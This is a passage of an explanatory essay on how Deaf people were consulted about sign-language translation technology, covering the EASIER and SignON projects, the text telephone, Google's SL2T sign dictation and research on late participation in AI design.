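The clearest effect of consultation on SignON was to narrow the app's intended uses. The original plan included conversations between colleagues or between clients and service providers, and urgent news during emergencies, provided the signing was as good as a human's. Late in the project, the team limited its scenarios to low-stakes uses and chose hospitality as the main demonstration.

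CORDIS's *When you do not speak or sign the same language* describes the result. A deaf woman from Ireland arrives at a hotel in Spain on her way to a conference. She doesn't know Spanish and has no time to exchange notes in English. She signs to the app in Irish Sign Language, and the clerk reads her message in Spanish. The clerk answers aloud, and an avatar signs the reply. If the app gets her room number wrong, she or the clerk will probably notice, and they will lose a minute.

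De Meulder and colleagues say the change happened because users had rejected some of the planned uses and the team needed a coherent demonstration by the end of the project. They do not say how much each reason mattered. Conversations at a hotel desk are predictable and use a small vocabulary, which would have appealed to engineers with little data even if nobody had objected to the alternatives.

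The new scenario also went further than some Deaf organisations had said they would accept. In 2018 the World Federation of the Deaf and the interpreters' association WASLI approved avatars for hotel information only if it was prerecorded and not interactive. SignON's scenario was set in the same kind of place but involved a live conversation, so it only partly followed the organisations' position. It is still a reasonable subject for research, since hardly anyone would come to harm.

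Asking about uses early therefore did some good, even without prototypes, because people can know that they don't want an avatar announcing a flood without having seen one. SignON's plan also allowed the team to act on such answers, since its stated objective on CORDIS was to "(re)define" the app's uses together with deaf communities. EASIER's plan allowed for changes after the first evaluation, because the team had scheduled a second round of development. Neither plan made comparable room for the views of people who didn't want a translation app or who thought it was too early to build one.

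The technical results gave some support to the view that it was too early. SignON aimed to demonstrate a prototype in an operational environment but finished one level short of that on the European Commission's technology readiness scale. Shterionov and colleagues name the shortage of good data as one of the main challenges, and two smaller, separately funded projects had to start collecting better data.

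De Meulder and colleagues argue that deaf people should rate poor translations even when everyone expects low scores, because the Commission can see from the scores how far the technology still has to go. The Commission might then decide to fund data and separate components before funding a complete translation system. It could have reached that decision before the call by asking Deaf organisations and sign-language researchers what they needed first. Instead, it specified finished apps and excluded fundamental research.

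SignON also described its benefits inconsistently, even with a Deaf partner. In its report for the first 18 months, SignON predicted "a huge benefit to society" from a service available "in lieu of interpreters", then denied in the next sentence that the app was meant to replace interpreters. A health official who reads only the first of these sentences could take it as support for cutting the interpreting budget.

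### Who led, and who did the extra work?

Neither project had a deaf academic as principal investigator, the researcher with overall responsibility. Eleni Efthimiou, who led EASIER's scientific work, and Andy Way and Dimitar Shterionov, who led SignON, are all hearing. Several partners employed deaf people, but only EUD and the Flemish Sign Language Centre, a Deaf-led partner in SignON, had deaf staff in leadership roles. They led communication and the work of involving users, who were supposed to evaluate the translation systems.

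EUD still had real influence, contributing to 11 of EASIER's 12 areas of work and six of SignON's nine. It arguably reached partnership on Arnstein's ladder in the parts it led, since it could negotiate over the methods and decide how to carry them out. People who came to a SignON event were closer to consultation, because they could speak but had no vote on what happened next.

Deaf experts also made up four of the six scientific advisers on SignON's board and two of the four on EASIER's, a clear improvement on Content4All's board, which had no signers. But the deaf advisers were unpaid, and De Meulder and colleagues describe their contribution as valuable but limited. They contributed mainly before important occasions such as the Commission's reviews. An adviser consulted shortly before a review can help the team present its work better but has little chance to change its direction.

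The deaf partners' largest unplanned cost was what De Meulder and colleagues call invisible labour, meaning necessary work that nobody had put in the budget or the job description. Some examples are:

- **Teaching colleagues.** Hearing professionals led EASIER's communications but had no experience of addressing deaf audiences. EUD coached them to put signing presenters first and to use clear animations.
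- **Finding people.** None of SignON's Spanish partners seemed to have contacts in the Spanish signing community. Van Landuyt, a Belgian who lived in Spain, used his own network to help organise the event in Madrid.
- **Arranging access.** Partners often forgot to book interpreters, so deaf colleagues did it. A single SignON meeting could involve Irish, Flemish and Dutch sign languages as well as International Sign, which deaf people use across national borders.
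- **Working through interpreters.** Many interpreters did not know the technical subject. Deaf staff had to make sense of imperfect interpretation and sometimes changed their own signing so that the interpreters could follow.

Some hearing colleagues also pressed deaf staff to sign for the projects' data collection. They asked hearing staff too, but with so few deaf people in a consortium of more than 60, the deaf staff felt singled out.

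All of this took paid hours away from the work EUD had agreed to do. A small organisation that spends a morning looking for an interpreter has less time to analyse focus groups. Eventually EUD lacked the capacity to coach some partners who needed it, so the extra work harmed the consultation as well as the people doing it.

Paying for access also caused difficulty. EUD managed its own access budget in EASIER, but in SignON the host of each meeting generally paid and could book interpreters who suited its own staff but not everyone else's. When EUD hosted, it often hired Flemish Sign Language interpreters, which worked for the Belgian partners but not for Irish or Dutch colleagues. A few partners also tried to get EUD to pay for translating their local materials, though De Meulder and colleagues say this was uncommon.

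### Too many questions and too little to look at

Both projects consulted signers in the Netherlands at about the same time about a similar kind of app. Within each project, partners also asked signers in several countries similar questions and often got similar answers. Some partners began to see this as a waste of participants' time, even when participants were paid.

De Meulder and colleagues use the term "co-creation fatigue" for the weariness caused by repeated requests to help develop technology. They expect it to get worse, because the number of sign-language AI projects is growing and much of the European funding goes to a few small countries. A signer in one of those countries may spend an evening explaining why she doesn't trust automatic translation, see no improvement in her daily life, and then be asked to explain it again to another team.

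Repeating consultations has some value, because a question about signs for gender or identity may need a different answer in each language, and an event can inform people as well as collect their opinions. But teams that plan to ask the same general questions could share the answers. De Meulder and colleagues also recommend less conventional methods, such as the Dublin performance. A performance gives the audience something to enjoy in their own language, though it costs more to organise than a questionnaire and is harder to compare across countries.

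Signers were tiring of questions, and some developers were reluctant to show them anything. Partners in one earlier project had shown Deaf viewers pose videos, which reduce a signer to a moving stick figure, and the viewers had reacted badly. When EASIER and SignON began, those partners did not want to use similar videos in a rating exercise.

Developers' fear of showing rough work is understandable, but hiding the work until it looks respectable makes the problem worse, because by then it is hard to change. EASIER's planned evaluations helped because everyone had to show something by a set date. EUD also made sure participants knew the work was unfinished. SignON had no such date, so cautious developers could keep their prototypes to themselves.

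Showing people the technology early can still produce unhelpful answers. Many people, deaf and hearing, say "avatar" when they mean the whole translation system, although the avatar only displays the result. Participants watching an avatar video might focus on a minor detail and not mention whether they understood the signing. A facilitator has to explain what the technology does and ask a precise question, such as what will happen on Tuesday according to the video. De Meulder and colleagues therefore treat explaining the technology as part of consulting people about it.

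### Whom could EUD speak for?

The same caution led hearing partners to give EUD's opinion a lot of weight, sometimes more than the opinions of other deaf people present. This protected them from repeating old mistakes, but it also meant that a small organisation could end up speaking for deaf people all over Europe.

EUD sometimes refused to answer for other deaf people. When developers discussed what a non-binary avatar should look like, its staff felt they could not speak for non-binary deaf people. They tried to interview some, but did not always have the time or money. In another case, EUD wanted to hear from deaf people from ethnic minorities but recognised that it was predominantly white. It asked an outside group, Saved By The Sign, to recruit participants and lead the discussion while EUD staff mostly observed.

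The choice of facilitator seems to have affected who came. In one round of evaluation, the only group known to include non-binary participants was the one with a non-binary facilitator. A single case proves little, but both projects recruited largely through personal and professional contacts, and facilitators tend to know people like themselves.

The format of a meeting also mattered. Some deafblind participants found one-to-one interviews more accessible than groups, and some older people felt more comfortable alone with an interviewer than in a discussion with younger people who seemed to know more about technology. A team that ran only group discussions would have heard less from both. SignON held no focus groups in British Sign Language, one of the five languages its app was meant to support, because the consortium had no UK partner.

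CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, EASIER's final report, says that 152 "deaf and hearing individuals" took part in evaluations across seven language communities and that they shaped the app, the avatar and the translation models. We can tell from the total that the project reached well beyond its own staff, but not how many of the 152 were deaf or whose requests the developers followed when people disagreed.

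Outsiders can't easily find out what happened, partly because published details could identify participants. Signing communities are small, so a reader may recognise someone from their country, job and one remark about a previous project. EUD and its partner therefore kept the report on EASIER's first focus groups confidential. This protected the participants, but it also prevents anyone outside the project from comparing what participants asked for with what the developers built. Publishing a list of requests, without quotations or personal details, would have kept most of that protection and made it easier to hold the developers to account.

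### Seven lessons, and what an earlier start would fix

De Meulder and colleagues end with seven lessons, which they do not sort by timing and power. Sorting them this way shows which problems a team could solve by starting sooner.

| Lesson | What it asks of a project | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise deaf partners' invisible labour as work | Put coaching, recruitment and arranging access into the plan and the budget | Power |
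| Manage expectations about the technology | Tell people what stage it has reached and what their feedback can still change | Timing |
| "Crip" co-creation | Design meetings and deadlines around disabled colleagues' needs from the start | Timing |
| Find other methods to reduce fatigue | Stop putting the same questions to the same people, and vary how they take part | Timing |
| Consider who gives feedback | Seek out people with different backgrounds and levels of expertise | Power |
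| Make sure co-creation is more than virtue signalling | Give deaf partners a part in analysis and decisions, and a share of the credit | Power |
| Foster deaf leadership | Let deaf researchers set the agenda, with hearing researchers in support | Power |

Disabled writers and activists made the verb "crip" from an old insult. To crip a process means to redesign it so that disabled people no longer have to adapt to everyone else's habits. De Meulder gives an example from another AI project, intended for disabled people, in which she was the only disabled member of a large consortium. The organisers called meetings only a day ahead, which left no realistic time to book an interpreter, although they could easily have given more notice.

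The two columns overlap. Invisible labour is partly a matter of timing, because a team has to budget for it before the project begins. Fatigue is partly a matter of power, since people would probably tire less quickly of being asked if their answers had more effect. Managing expectations also depends on money, because applicants often have to exaggerate what the technology can do to win a grant and then lower the hopes they raised.

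Starting earlier would have fixed several of the problems in EASIER and SignON. With more time, EUD might have persuaded SignON's partners to schedule prototypes, interviewed more non-binary signers, and obtained a proper budget for interpreters. Starting earlier would not have changed who led the research or whose careers benefited from it. De Meulder and colleagues observe that hearing researchers can advance through their association with inclusive projects, while their deaf partners stay in the same roles.

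They consider leadership perhaps the most important lesson, which they distinguish from adding deaf people to every project. There are too few deaf researchers and organisations for that, and those who exist would burn out. Van Landuyt made the same point to Health Tech World: "Just including deaf people in a project is not a structural solution." He said researchers often invite deaf colleagues only after conceiving the idea and building the team.

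Others share this view, though most of them were already close to the subject. According to Martel Innovate, which coordinated EASIER, Van Landuyt used the projects' joint closing event in November 2023 to call for deaf professionals "at the steering wheel". SignON's *Sign Language Technology* (2022), a guide for policymakers and researchers, also recommends that deaf communities steer research and development. In the global survey *Nothing about us without us*, participants across regions stressed that deaf and hard-of-hearing people should lead the design.

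We cannot tell from EASIER and SignON whether deaf leadership would have worked better, because neither project was led by deaf people. A deaf principal investigator would still have had to build the app the Commission specified, with the same shortage of data, and would still have needed interpreters to work with hearing engineers. The shortage of deaf researchers also limits how many projects they could lead. De Meulder and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that every sign-language technology project should help train more deaf researchers, in machine learning as well as in linguistics and Deaf Studies. They also want national Deaf associations to learn enough about the technology to give developers clear answers when approached.

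EUD has since tried to set terms for developers in advance. The ethical framework it published with Venade's study in 2025 would require developers to pay signers in proportion to how long and how widely they use the recordings. Developers would also have to ask again before using a recording for a new purpose, and get separate written permission before copying anyone's face or signing style in an avatar. EUD has also published a model contract that a signer or small association can present to a developer before the first recording.

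## What happened when Deaf people chose what to build?

In EASIER and SignON, deaf partners could influence how to build a translation app but not whether to build one. Two other projects began with deaf people's ideas. Three deaf Americans developed the text telephone in the 1960s, and in August 2026 Google released a system, conceived by a Deaf employee, that lets signers dictate to their phones.

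### The text telephone

By the early 1960s most American households had a telephone, but it was little use to anyone who couldn't hear the person at the other end. A deaf woman who wanted to see a doctor had to write a letter, turn up in person, or ask a hearing neighbour or one of her children to call, and whoever called would learn why she was going.

James Marsters, a deaf orthodontist in Pasadena, California, wanted a telephone he could use without help. He turned to Robert Weitbrecht, a deaf physicist at the Stanford Research Institute. Weitbrecht was an amateur radio operator who already exchanged typed messages by radio with a teletypewriter, an electric typewriter that makes a distant machine print whatever someone types. News agencies and businesses had used teletypewriters for decades. In 1964 Weitbrecht and Marsters held a typed conversation over an ordinary long-distance telephone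 line. Andrew Saks, a deaf businessman, worked with them to turn the invention into a product.

Teletypewriters communicated in electrical pulses, while telephone lines carried sound, so Weitbrecht built a device to convert one into the other. The caller dialled and laid the handset in a cradle, with a small loudspeaker against the mouthpiece and a microphone against the earpiece. Each key had a code of five on-or-off units, and the device played a tone of 1,400 hertz for "on" and 1,800 hertz for "off". At the other end, a matching device turned the tones back into pulses, and a second teletypewriter printed the letter.

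Each unit lasted 22 milliseconds. With the signals that marked its start and end, a character took the time of seven and a half units:

7.5 × 22 ms = 165 ms, or about six characters a second

That is roughly 60 words a minute, faster than most people type. Both machines used the same two tones, so only one person could type at a time. Callers typed GA ("go ahead") to give the other person a turn.

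AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, did not let customers attach other companies' equipment to it. Weitbrecht's device needed no wiring to the telephone, but AT&T had also objected to the Carterfone, which connected two-way radios to the telephone by sound alone. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission ruled against AT&T in the Carterfone case. A hearing businessman had brought the case for his own reasons, but deaf callers benefited. Harry Lang's history of the text telephone, *A Phone of Our Own* (2000), is subtitled *The Deaf Insurrection Against Ma Bell* ("Ma Bell" was a nickname for AT&T).

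The other obstacle was that people could use a text telephone only to call others who had one, and teletypewriters were heavy, noisy and expensive to buy new. In 1968 AT&T agreed to release machines it had retired. The National Association of the Deaf and the Alexander Graham Bell Association, which promoted teaching deaf children to speak, set up an organisation to distribute them. The two associations disagreed about signing, but they could work together on a device that carried typed English without settling that question. Volunteers, many of them deaf, repaired the machines and installed them in people's homes. Smaller electronic models helped the number in use grow from a handful in the mid-1960s to tens of thousands by the early 1980s.

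Deaf people still needed a way to call hearing people who had no machine. In relay services, an operator read the typed words aloud and typed the spoken reply. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 required telephone companies to offer relay across the country and set the standard that the service should be "functionally equivalent" to an ordinary telephone call.

The inventors of the text telephone were professional men who were comfortable in written English, and the device was less useful to signers who were less comfortable in it. Many American signers moved to videophones in the 2000s, when they could make calls in ASL. But the inventors had identified a need they knew first-hand, and they owned the company that sold the device, so they could have refused if AT&T or a hearing charity had wanted them to build something else.

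### Signing to your own phone

Google's system, SL2T (short for "sign-language-to-text"), also began with something deaf people could not do on a device most people owned. Hearing people can talk to a phone instead of typing, but Starner, Sepah and colleagues (2023) wrote on Google's TensorFlow blog that most deaf and hard-of-hearing people cannot use their voice to start a search or give a command. Google DeepMind credits Sam Sepah, a Deaf employee who managed machine-learning research programmes at Google, with conceiving SL2T.

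Sepah had worked on a smaller version of the same idea. Sepah and staff of the Deaf media organisation DPAN contributed to *Tap to Sign*, a project in which Hassan, Glasser and colleagues studied ASL as a way to enter text on smartphones. The researchers concluded that recognising fingerspelling was worthwhile if users could get enough practice with it, or as part of a broader signing system. Their slides describe a dataset of more than three million fingerspelled characters from over 100 Deaf signers. Glove inventors had also started with the alphabet, but phone users have more reason to spell because they often enter names and addresses in searches and messages.

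SL2T translates whole sentences. When someone signs to the phone's front camera, software on the phone locates points on the hands, arms, head, face and upper body in each frame. The phone sends only the coordinates of these points to Google's servers and discards the video. A model on the server turns the sequence of coordinates into English without first producing glosses, and the text appears while the person is still signing.

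Google DeepMind trained the model on more than 100,000 hours of data from over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it ASL. In the company's experiments, a model trained on many languages did better than models trained on one. Because the team dropped glosses, the model's vocabulary wasn't limited to a fixed list of labels, and the team could train it on recordings without paying anyone to label each sign.

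Sending coordinates hides the signer's appearance from the server, but not what she signs. It also makes the translation depend on the tracking software, because the model can't recover a raised eyebrow that the tracker missed. Google DeepMind says it collected data with Deaf partners, but its announcement doesn't explain where the 100,000 hours came from or what the people in them agreed to.

The developers also dealt with problems they would not have found with a benchmark. They improved how the model handles left-handed signers, who by their estimate make up 10% of signers, and people who sign with one hand while holding the phone in the other. They worked to stop the model from inventing sentences when nobody was signing.

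### What does a score of 70 mean?

Google DeepMind reports a score of 70 BLEURT on FLEURS-ASL, a test of ASL-to-English translation, and says this is well above any previous result. The model had not trained on the test's examples. BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings of translations to predict how people would rate a new translation, which it compares with a reference. Unlike BLEU, it can give credit for a correct paraphrase.

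BLEURT compares a translation with a reference sentence in English, without using the signing, so a score of 70 does not mean that 70% of the sentences are right. SL2T scored above the human baseline of 64.6 for translating single sentences on this benchmark. This doesn't show that SL2T translates ASL better than people do, because a human translator can lose points for wording that differs from the reference.

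One of Google DeepMind's published examples shows the errors SL2T can still make. The original English sentence describes a feathered, warm-blooded bird of prey that people believed had walked upright, "with claws like the Velociraptor". SL2T translated the ASL version as a description of a creature that "eats grey" and walks on two legs like a velociraptor. It misread the fast fingerspelling of "prey" as "grey". It also left out the claws, which were signed with a classifier (a handshape that depicts an object), and compared the animal's walk, rather than its claws, to a velociraptor's.

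A reader would notice "eats grey" and suspect a mistake. The omission of the claws is harder to catch because the sentence makes sense without them. The same kind of error in a message to a pharmacist could remove a detail about a symptom without leaving any sign.

### What the impact report allows

Google set up an AI Sign Language Advisory Committee and wrote an impact report with it for the tool's release. According to Now Toronto's *‘This is what AI should be used for’*, the report describes this version as suitable for low-stakes uses such as messages, web searches, notes and casual conversation. Google says the tool should not replace qualified interpreters in high-stakes settings. Glenn (2026) put the restriction in the headline, *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*.

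| Permitted uses | Excluded use | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, web searches, notes, casual conversation | Replacing a qualified interpreter where the stakes are high | Regional signs, details of grammar, facial expressions, rare signs, fast fingerspelling |

These limits follow the preferences signers had expressed in surveys and exclude most of the settings that Deaf organisations had worried about, including hospitals and courts. But the limits are only advice to users. SL2T works wherever Gboard, Google's keyboard app, accepts text, whether the user is writing to a friend or a surgeon.

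A better safeguard is that the signer sees the English before she sends it and can switch to typing to correct it. A glove's loudspeaker played the translation to a hearing listener, and the wearer had no way to check it. But checking the text works only for signers who read English well, so it gives the least protection to those who would benefit most from avoiding written English.

The system can also help with conversation. In Live Transcribe, Google's captioning app, a deaf person can read what a hearing person says and sign a reply, which the app displays as text. This addresses the complaint that gloves worked in only one direction. Conversation is riskier than dictation, though, because the other person may read a mistake before the signer can fix it.

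### Could Google have been told no?

Google DeepMind calls the committee a "participatory governance model" and says it brings together subject experts and many Deaf organisations from around the world. Its announcement does not name them, so a deaf reader can't easily tell whether her national association took part, or ask it what it objected to.

The company's account also distinguishes, at least implicitly, between what the committee did jointly with Google and what it could only influence.

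| Decision | Deaf people's part in it, by Google DeepMind's account |
|---|---|
| What to build | Sepah, an employee, conceived the project |
| How to collect data and evaluate the system | Deaf partners helped with data, and Deaf users took part in studies |
| What to develop next | The committee can "directly influence" priorities |
| What to say about limits | The committee and Google wrote the impact report together |
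| Whether and when to release | No stated right to approve or refuse |

The committee had the most power over the impact report because its members were co-authors and could refuse to sign it. Google would also have been embarrassed if the committee had publicly disowned the release. This gave members some leverage over the limits and how frankly the company described the errors. Writing the report looks like partnership on Arnstein's ladder, while influencing priorities is closer to placation.

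So the committee could have objected, but nothing Google has published would have required the company to comply. Google says it plans to write joint reports for all "major" sign-language releases, which leaves the company to decide which releases are major.

Unlike the outside advisers, Sepah was there at the beginning, when the team decided what the system was for. But he was an employee, and his employer could have changed the aim or dropped the project. The acknowledgements list him among people who gave additional support, separately from the core team that developed the model and the team that built it into Android. That listing is weak evidence of how much he influenced the work, since a person can shape a project without writing its code. Still, it makes SL2T a less clear example of Deaf leadership than the text telephone, whose inventors answered to nobody.

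### What users have said so far

Google DeepMind says its testers found signing in ASL faster, more natural and "more delightful" than typing in English. It gives no figures for speed and does not say how many testers it had.

Public praise has mostly come from people whose connection with signing is unclear. Now Toronto quotes several enthusiastic Reddit users, none of whom it identifies as Deaf. One thought the tool seemed good for "deaf and or mute people", which suggests an outsider's view. Android Authority's *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo* (2026) describes a video in which the phone keeps up with someone signing, but does not say whether that person was Deaf. The article explains that a signer might want the feature even though typing can be quicker, because for many Deaf people typing means writing in a second language.

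Five months before the release, Northeastern University's *Survey finds skepticism of sign language tech among Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing community* reported that many respondents to the global survey led by Saki Imai doubted that such technology was useful, which gave reason to expect a cooler reception. The respondents were answering questions about earlier systems, and some might change their minds after trying SL2T. A study of Deaf users who had used the feature for several months would be much better evidence than either the survey or the launch publicity.

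Some people had publicly supported the general idea before the launch. In April 2026, the provost of Gallaudet University, which teaches deaf students in ASL and English, looked forward to Deaf people using AI in "direct ASL rather than typing queries in English". SL2T does almost exactly this when someone signs a question to Google's Gemini assistant.

At first few people could try the feature because it required a Pixel 11, which cost $899 in the United States according to Notebookcheck's *Google Pixel 11 turns American Sign Language into typed text*. The feature translated only from ASL to English. On 1 December 2026 Google extended it to some other Pixel phones and some Samsung and Motorola models. The phones must have Android 17 and Gemini Intelligence, a set of AI features available only on recent, mostly expensive models.

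Schenck (2026), in *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter*, told readers that their phone was ready to be their "on-demand ASL interpreter" even if they knew nobody who used ASL. The impact report had ruled out replacing interpreters where the stakes were high, and within four months a technology site, not Google itself, was recommending the tool to hearing people as an interpreter. The article shows how easily people can come to see a device for signers as a device for understanding signers. A receptionist who had read it might hold up a phone when a deaf patient arrived, and the patient would then have to sign to a stranger's camera. The software would be the same as on the patient's own phone, but the receptionist would have chosen when to use it.

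### A summit where most people were Deaf

Deaf people have also begun organising to set terms for many developers at once. On 16 and 17 April 2026, about 220 people from 14 countries, most of them Deaf, met in Boston for the SLxAI Summit. According to Boston University's *The First SLxAI Summit on Sign Language Technology*, attendees included staff from Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and officials from the Federal Communications Commission.

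The organisers ran a single programme so that nobody could attend the technical talks and skip the ones on ethics. The first day covered who the tools work for, how developers should handle data and who holds power once a product reaches users. The second covered practical matters such as building datasets responsibly. Hearing people were the minority in Boston, unlike in EASIER and SignON, where deaf partners had been outnumbered.

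Joseph Murray, president of the World Federation of the Deaf, told the summit that disabled people are "not recipients of your wonderful technology" but innovators. He told Gallaudet University that decision-makers often make commitments about AI without proper input from deaf communities, and that much of the work now is getting those communities' views into policy frameworks "before they harden". The federation had already held AI workshops in Nairobi with deaf decision-makers from 50 countries. Murray's top priority was to develop formal positions that would give deaf communities "real leverage".

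Data is one source of leverage. Gallaudet's provost pointed out that AI companies would find the university's large store of ASL material very valuable. An institution that controls recordings a company needs can set conditions for their use, or refuse. An advisory committee doesn't have this power unless its members hold something the company can't get elsewhere. Google has already collected 100,000 hours, so it may need such material less than a smaller developer would.

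Gallaudet is also building technology for its own purposes. ASL has no standard signs for many scientific terms, so one lecturer may fingerspell "photosynthesis" while another signs SUN and EXCHANGE. A project called BRIDGE is developing augmented-reality goggles that would recognise scientific terms and explain them with captions or a signing avatar. Deaf organisations have opposed avatars on the television news, but BRIDGE's avatar would help a student follow a lecture without replacing anyone, which is a reason to judge avatars by how they are used.

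### A toolkit for the people who buy

The Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET) grew out of the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting, which ran the #DeafSafeAI study. It brings together Deaf organisations, universities and sign language associations. In slides for a Colorado state advisory board, CoSET (2024) said its goal was standards that promote equity and "functional equivalence", the phrase that American law had applied to telephone relay.

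By April 2026, CoSET and the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force had released a toolkit to help decision-makers work out whether and how to use AI for interpreting. A hospital manager considering an automatic interpreter has more leverage than an adviser to its developer, because the manager can decline to buy it. If enough hospitals ask the same questions about errors and human alternatives, developers will have a commercial reason to answer them. The toolkit is too new for anyone to know whether it has affected any purchases.

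A purchasing guide has less effect on SL2T, which comes free with a phone, but CoSET plans to do more than publish a guide. Abraham Glasser, a Gallaudet professor and a leading figure in the coalition, described a realistic testing environment for technology intended for everyday conversations that would reveal risks before users encountered them. Live Transcribe would be an obvious candidate for this testing. Glasser also worked with Sepah on *Tap to Sign*. The field is so small that the people best qualified to test a product will often have worked with its makers, so CoSET should publish its methods along with its verdicts.

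### What two successes can and cannot show

SL2T is poor evidence that sign-language technology works when Deaf people are in charge, because it differs from the gloves in at least three ways. A Deaf employee conceived it, its purpose is to let signers operate their own phones, and its technology is far better. Its model tracks the face and body and was trained on an enormous amount of signing. Sepah could not have made SL2T with the technology of 2001, whatever his authority, and a hearing team with the same model and purpose might have made something that signers liked just as much.

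The text telephone separates these explanations a little better. Teletypewriters were old technology by 1964, and hearing engineers at AT&T knew far more about telephone lines than three deaf men working largely in their spare time. But the three men had a reason to connect teletypewriters to telephone lines. Their success suggests that people who live with a problem may notice a solution that experts have overlooked. It can't show how often this happens, because deaf inventors whose devices failed are much less likely to appear in histories.

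Other cases show that Deaf leadership is neither necessary nor sufficient for making technology that works well for deaf people. Hearing engineers developed text messaging for the general public, and deaf people adopted it enthusiastically. MotionSavvy had deaf founders but still faced doubts about how its system handled ASL grammar.

Both successes served the same purpose. They let deaf people do something they already wanted to do, with a machine they controlled, and without needing a hearing person to approve the result. Hearing designers could have chosen this purpose if they had known about it, but deaf people were more likely to know, and both projects involved a deaf person before anyone had decided what to make.

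We also know much less about SL2T's success than about the text telephone's. Deaf people paid for text telephones, repaired them and used them for decades. SL2T has been available for less than four months, and its high score and favourable launch do not show that signers will still be using it in a year.

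## Why does consultation fail when it comes late?

Few projects involve deaf people as early as the text telephone and Google's sign dictation did. *BSL is not for sale*, a Cambridge report by Louise Hickman, Alexa Hagerty and Rose Powell, found that public bodies buying AI for BSL often consult Deaf linguists, organisations and signers only to test systems that a supplier has already built. The report draws on existing research and policy, and does not count how many purchases went this way.

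In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, a study of AI research in general, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the researchers.

| What participants could do, or who chose them | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part because the project's leaders had picked them | 74 |
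| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Have a say in the model, such as what it should optimise | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as the solution | 0 |

Sixty-eight of the projects asked people about their preferences or values, and 57 of those asked only once. By then the team had usually decided what the system was for, or had limited the discussion to the interface.

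The zero in the last row partly reflects how the researchers searched. They looked for papers that described the design of an AI system, so they would probably have missed a project whose participants had talked the team out of using AI. The finding that only eight projects let participants influence the purpose is harder to explain away, because these teams had set out to be participatory.

Companies may do less. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. The practitioners involved stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers or complying with the law. The public guidance the paper reviews recommends involving them for other reasons, including giving affected people more power. Most of the practitioners came from a paid online panel, so they may not be typical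 of the industry. Still, *Co-Producing AI* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which teams consult people during a single phase while experts define the problem.

Late consultation can fail for four reasons. The best option may be missing from the options offered, changing the plan may have become too expensive, developers may treat objections as advice on details, and people who expect to be ignored may stop answering.

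### The best option may not be on the list

Let X be everything that someone could build, S the developer's shortlist, and v(x) the value of option x to signers. Even if the developer learns signers' preferences perfectly and builds their favourite from the shortlist, they lose:

loss = (highest v in X) − (highest v in S)

Suppose there are only four possibilities, with these invented values:

| Option | Value to signers | On the developer's shortlist? |
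|---|---|---|
| Sign-language glove | 1 | Yes |
| Broadcast avatar | 2 | Yes |
| Better interpreter booking | 7 | No |
| Sign dictation | 8 | No |

A perfect survey that covers only the first two options leads to the choice of the avatar, which is worth 2 to signers, when they could have had something worth 8.

The formula does not include the number of people surveyed. A small, badly run survey might lead the developer to pick the glove by mistake, which would raise the loss from 6 to 7, so better survey methods can reduce the loss by at most 1. Adding interpreter booking to the list would reduce it by 5, even if nobody thought of dictation. One signer who suggests interpreter booking before the developer settles the list can therefore reduce the loss more than thousands who compare the glove with the avatar.

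The options should also include building nothing. If signers thought the glove and the avatar would both do harm, one of them would still come out ahead in a survey that offered only those two. Delgado and colleagues report that earlier critics called it "pseudo-participation" when people only select or evaluate choices that someone else has defined.

The formula treats signers as if they agreed, which they often don't, and it gives no reason to object to late consultation when the developer's list already includes the best option. X also depends on who is choosing. A materials laboratory can't set up an interpreter-booking service, so its X may contain little besides gloves. A government or research funder has a much larger X and can lose much more by closing the list early. The European Commission closed its list early when it specified a translation app before EASIER and SignON existed.

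A short list of options can also make each one look better than it is. *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which 48 students and recent graduates tried paper prototypes of a household heating control. Some saw one design and others saw three. On a ten-point scale, a design with round dials averaged 9.08 when people saw it alone and 8.13 when they saw it with the others. A design with sliders fell from 7.92 to 6.89. The third design also scored lower when shown with the others, but that difference was not statistically significant.

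People who saw only one design were also more reluctant to criticise it. Before the experiment, Tohidi and colleagues had suggested that seeing several designs would show participants that the team had not yet committed to one. All three prototypes did the same job, so the experiment doesn't show how people compare devices with different purposes. But it does suggest that developers should be wary of a good score for an avatar that signers judged on its own.

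### When a robot's list leaves out the real goal

Robotics researchers have studied a mathematical version of this problem. Instead of writing out a robot's goal, engineers can have it infer what a person wants from what the person does. They give it a list of candidate goals, and the robot updates the probability of each one using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

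The probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1. A goal that isn't on the list starts with a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it.

Suppose a woman guides a robot's arm so that it keeps a cup of coffee away from her body, but the robot's list of possible goals contains only "keep away from the laptop" and "stay close to the table". If the laptop happens to be near her, each demonstration might be twice as likely under the laptop goal as under the table goal. If the robot starts with even odds, ten independent demonstrations would bring them to 1,024 to 1 in favour of the laptop goal. The robot would then assign a 99.9% probability to the wrong goal, and further demonstrations of the same kind would raise that probability.

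Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tried to make robots notice this kind of mistake. Their robot estimates a second quantity, β, along with the person's goal θ. If C is the cost of a movement x under that goal, the model is:

P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × C(x, θ))

When β is zero, every movement is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the robot learns nothing from the movements. When β is high, people strongly favour movements that suit their goal, so each movement is good evidence of that goal. If β comes out low for every goal on the list, the list is probably missing something.

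Twelve people guided a real robot arm holding a cup and were told to keep it away from their bodies. The robot could consider only efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. In one arrangement, the robot's confidence, β, was low for every goal, as the researchers had hoped. In another, the person was in a different place, and some demonstrations also kept the cup far from the laptop. From such a demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

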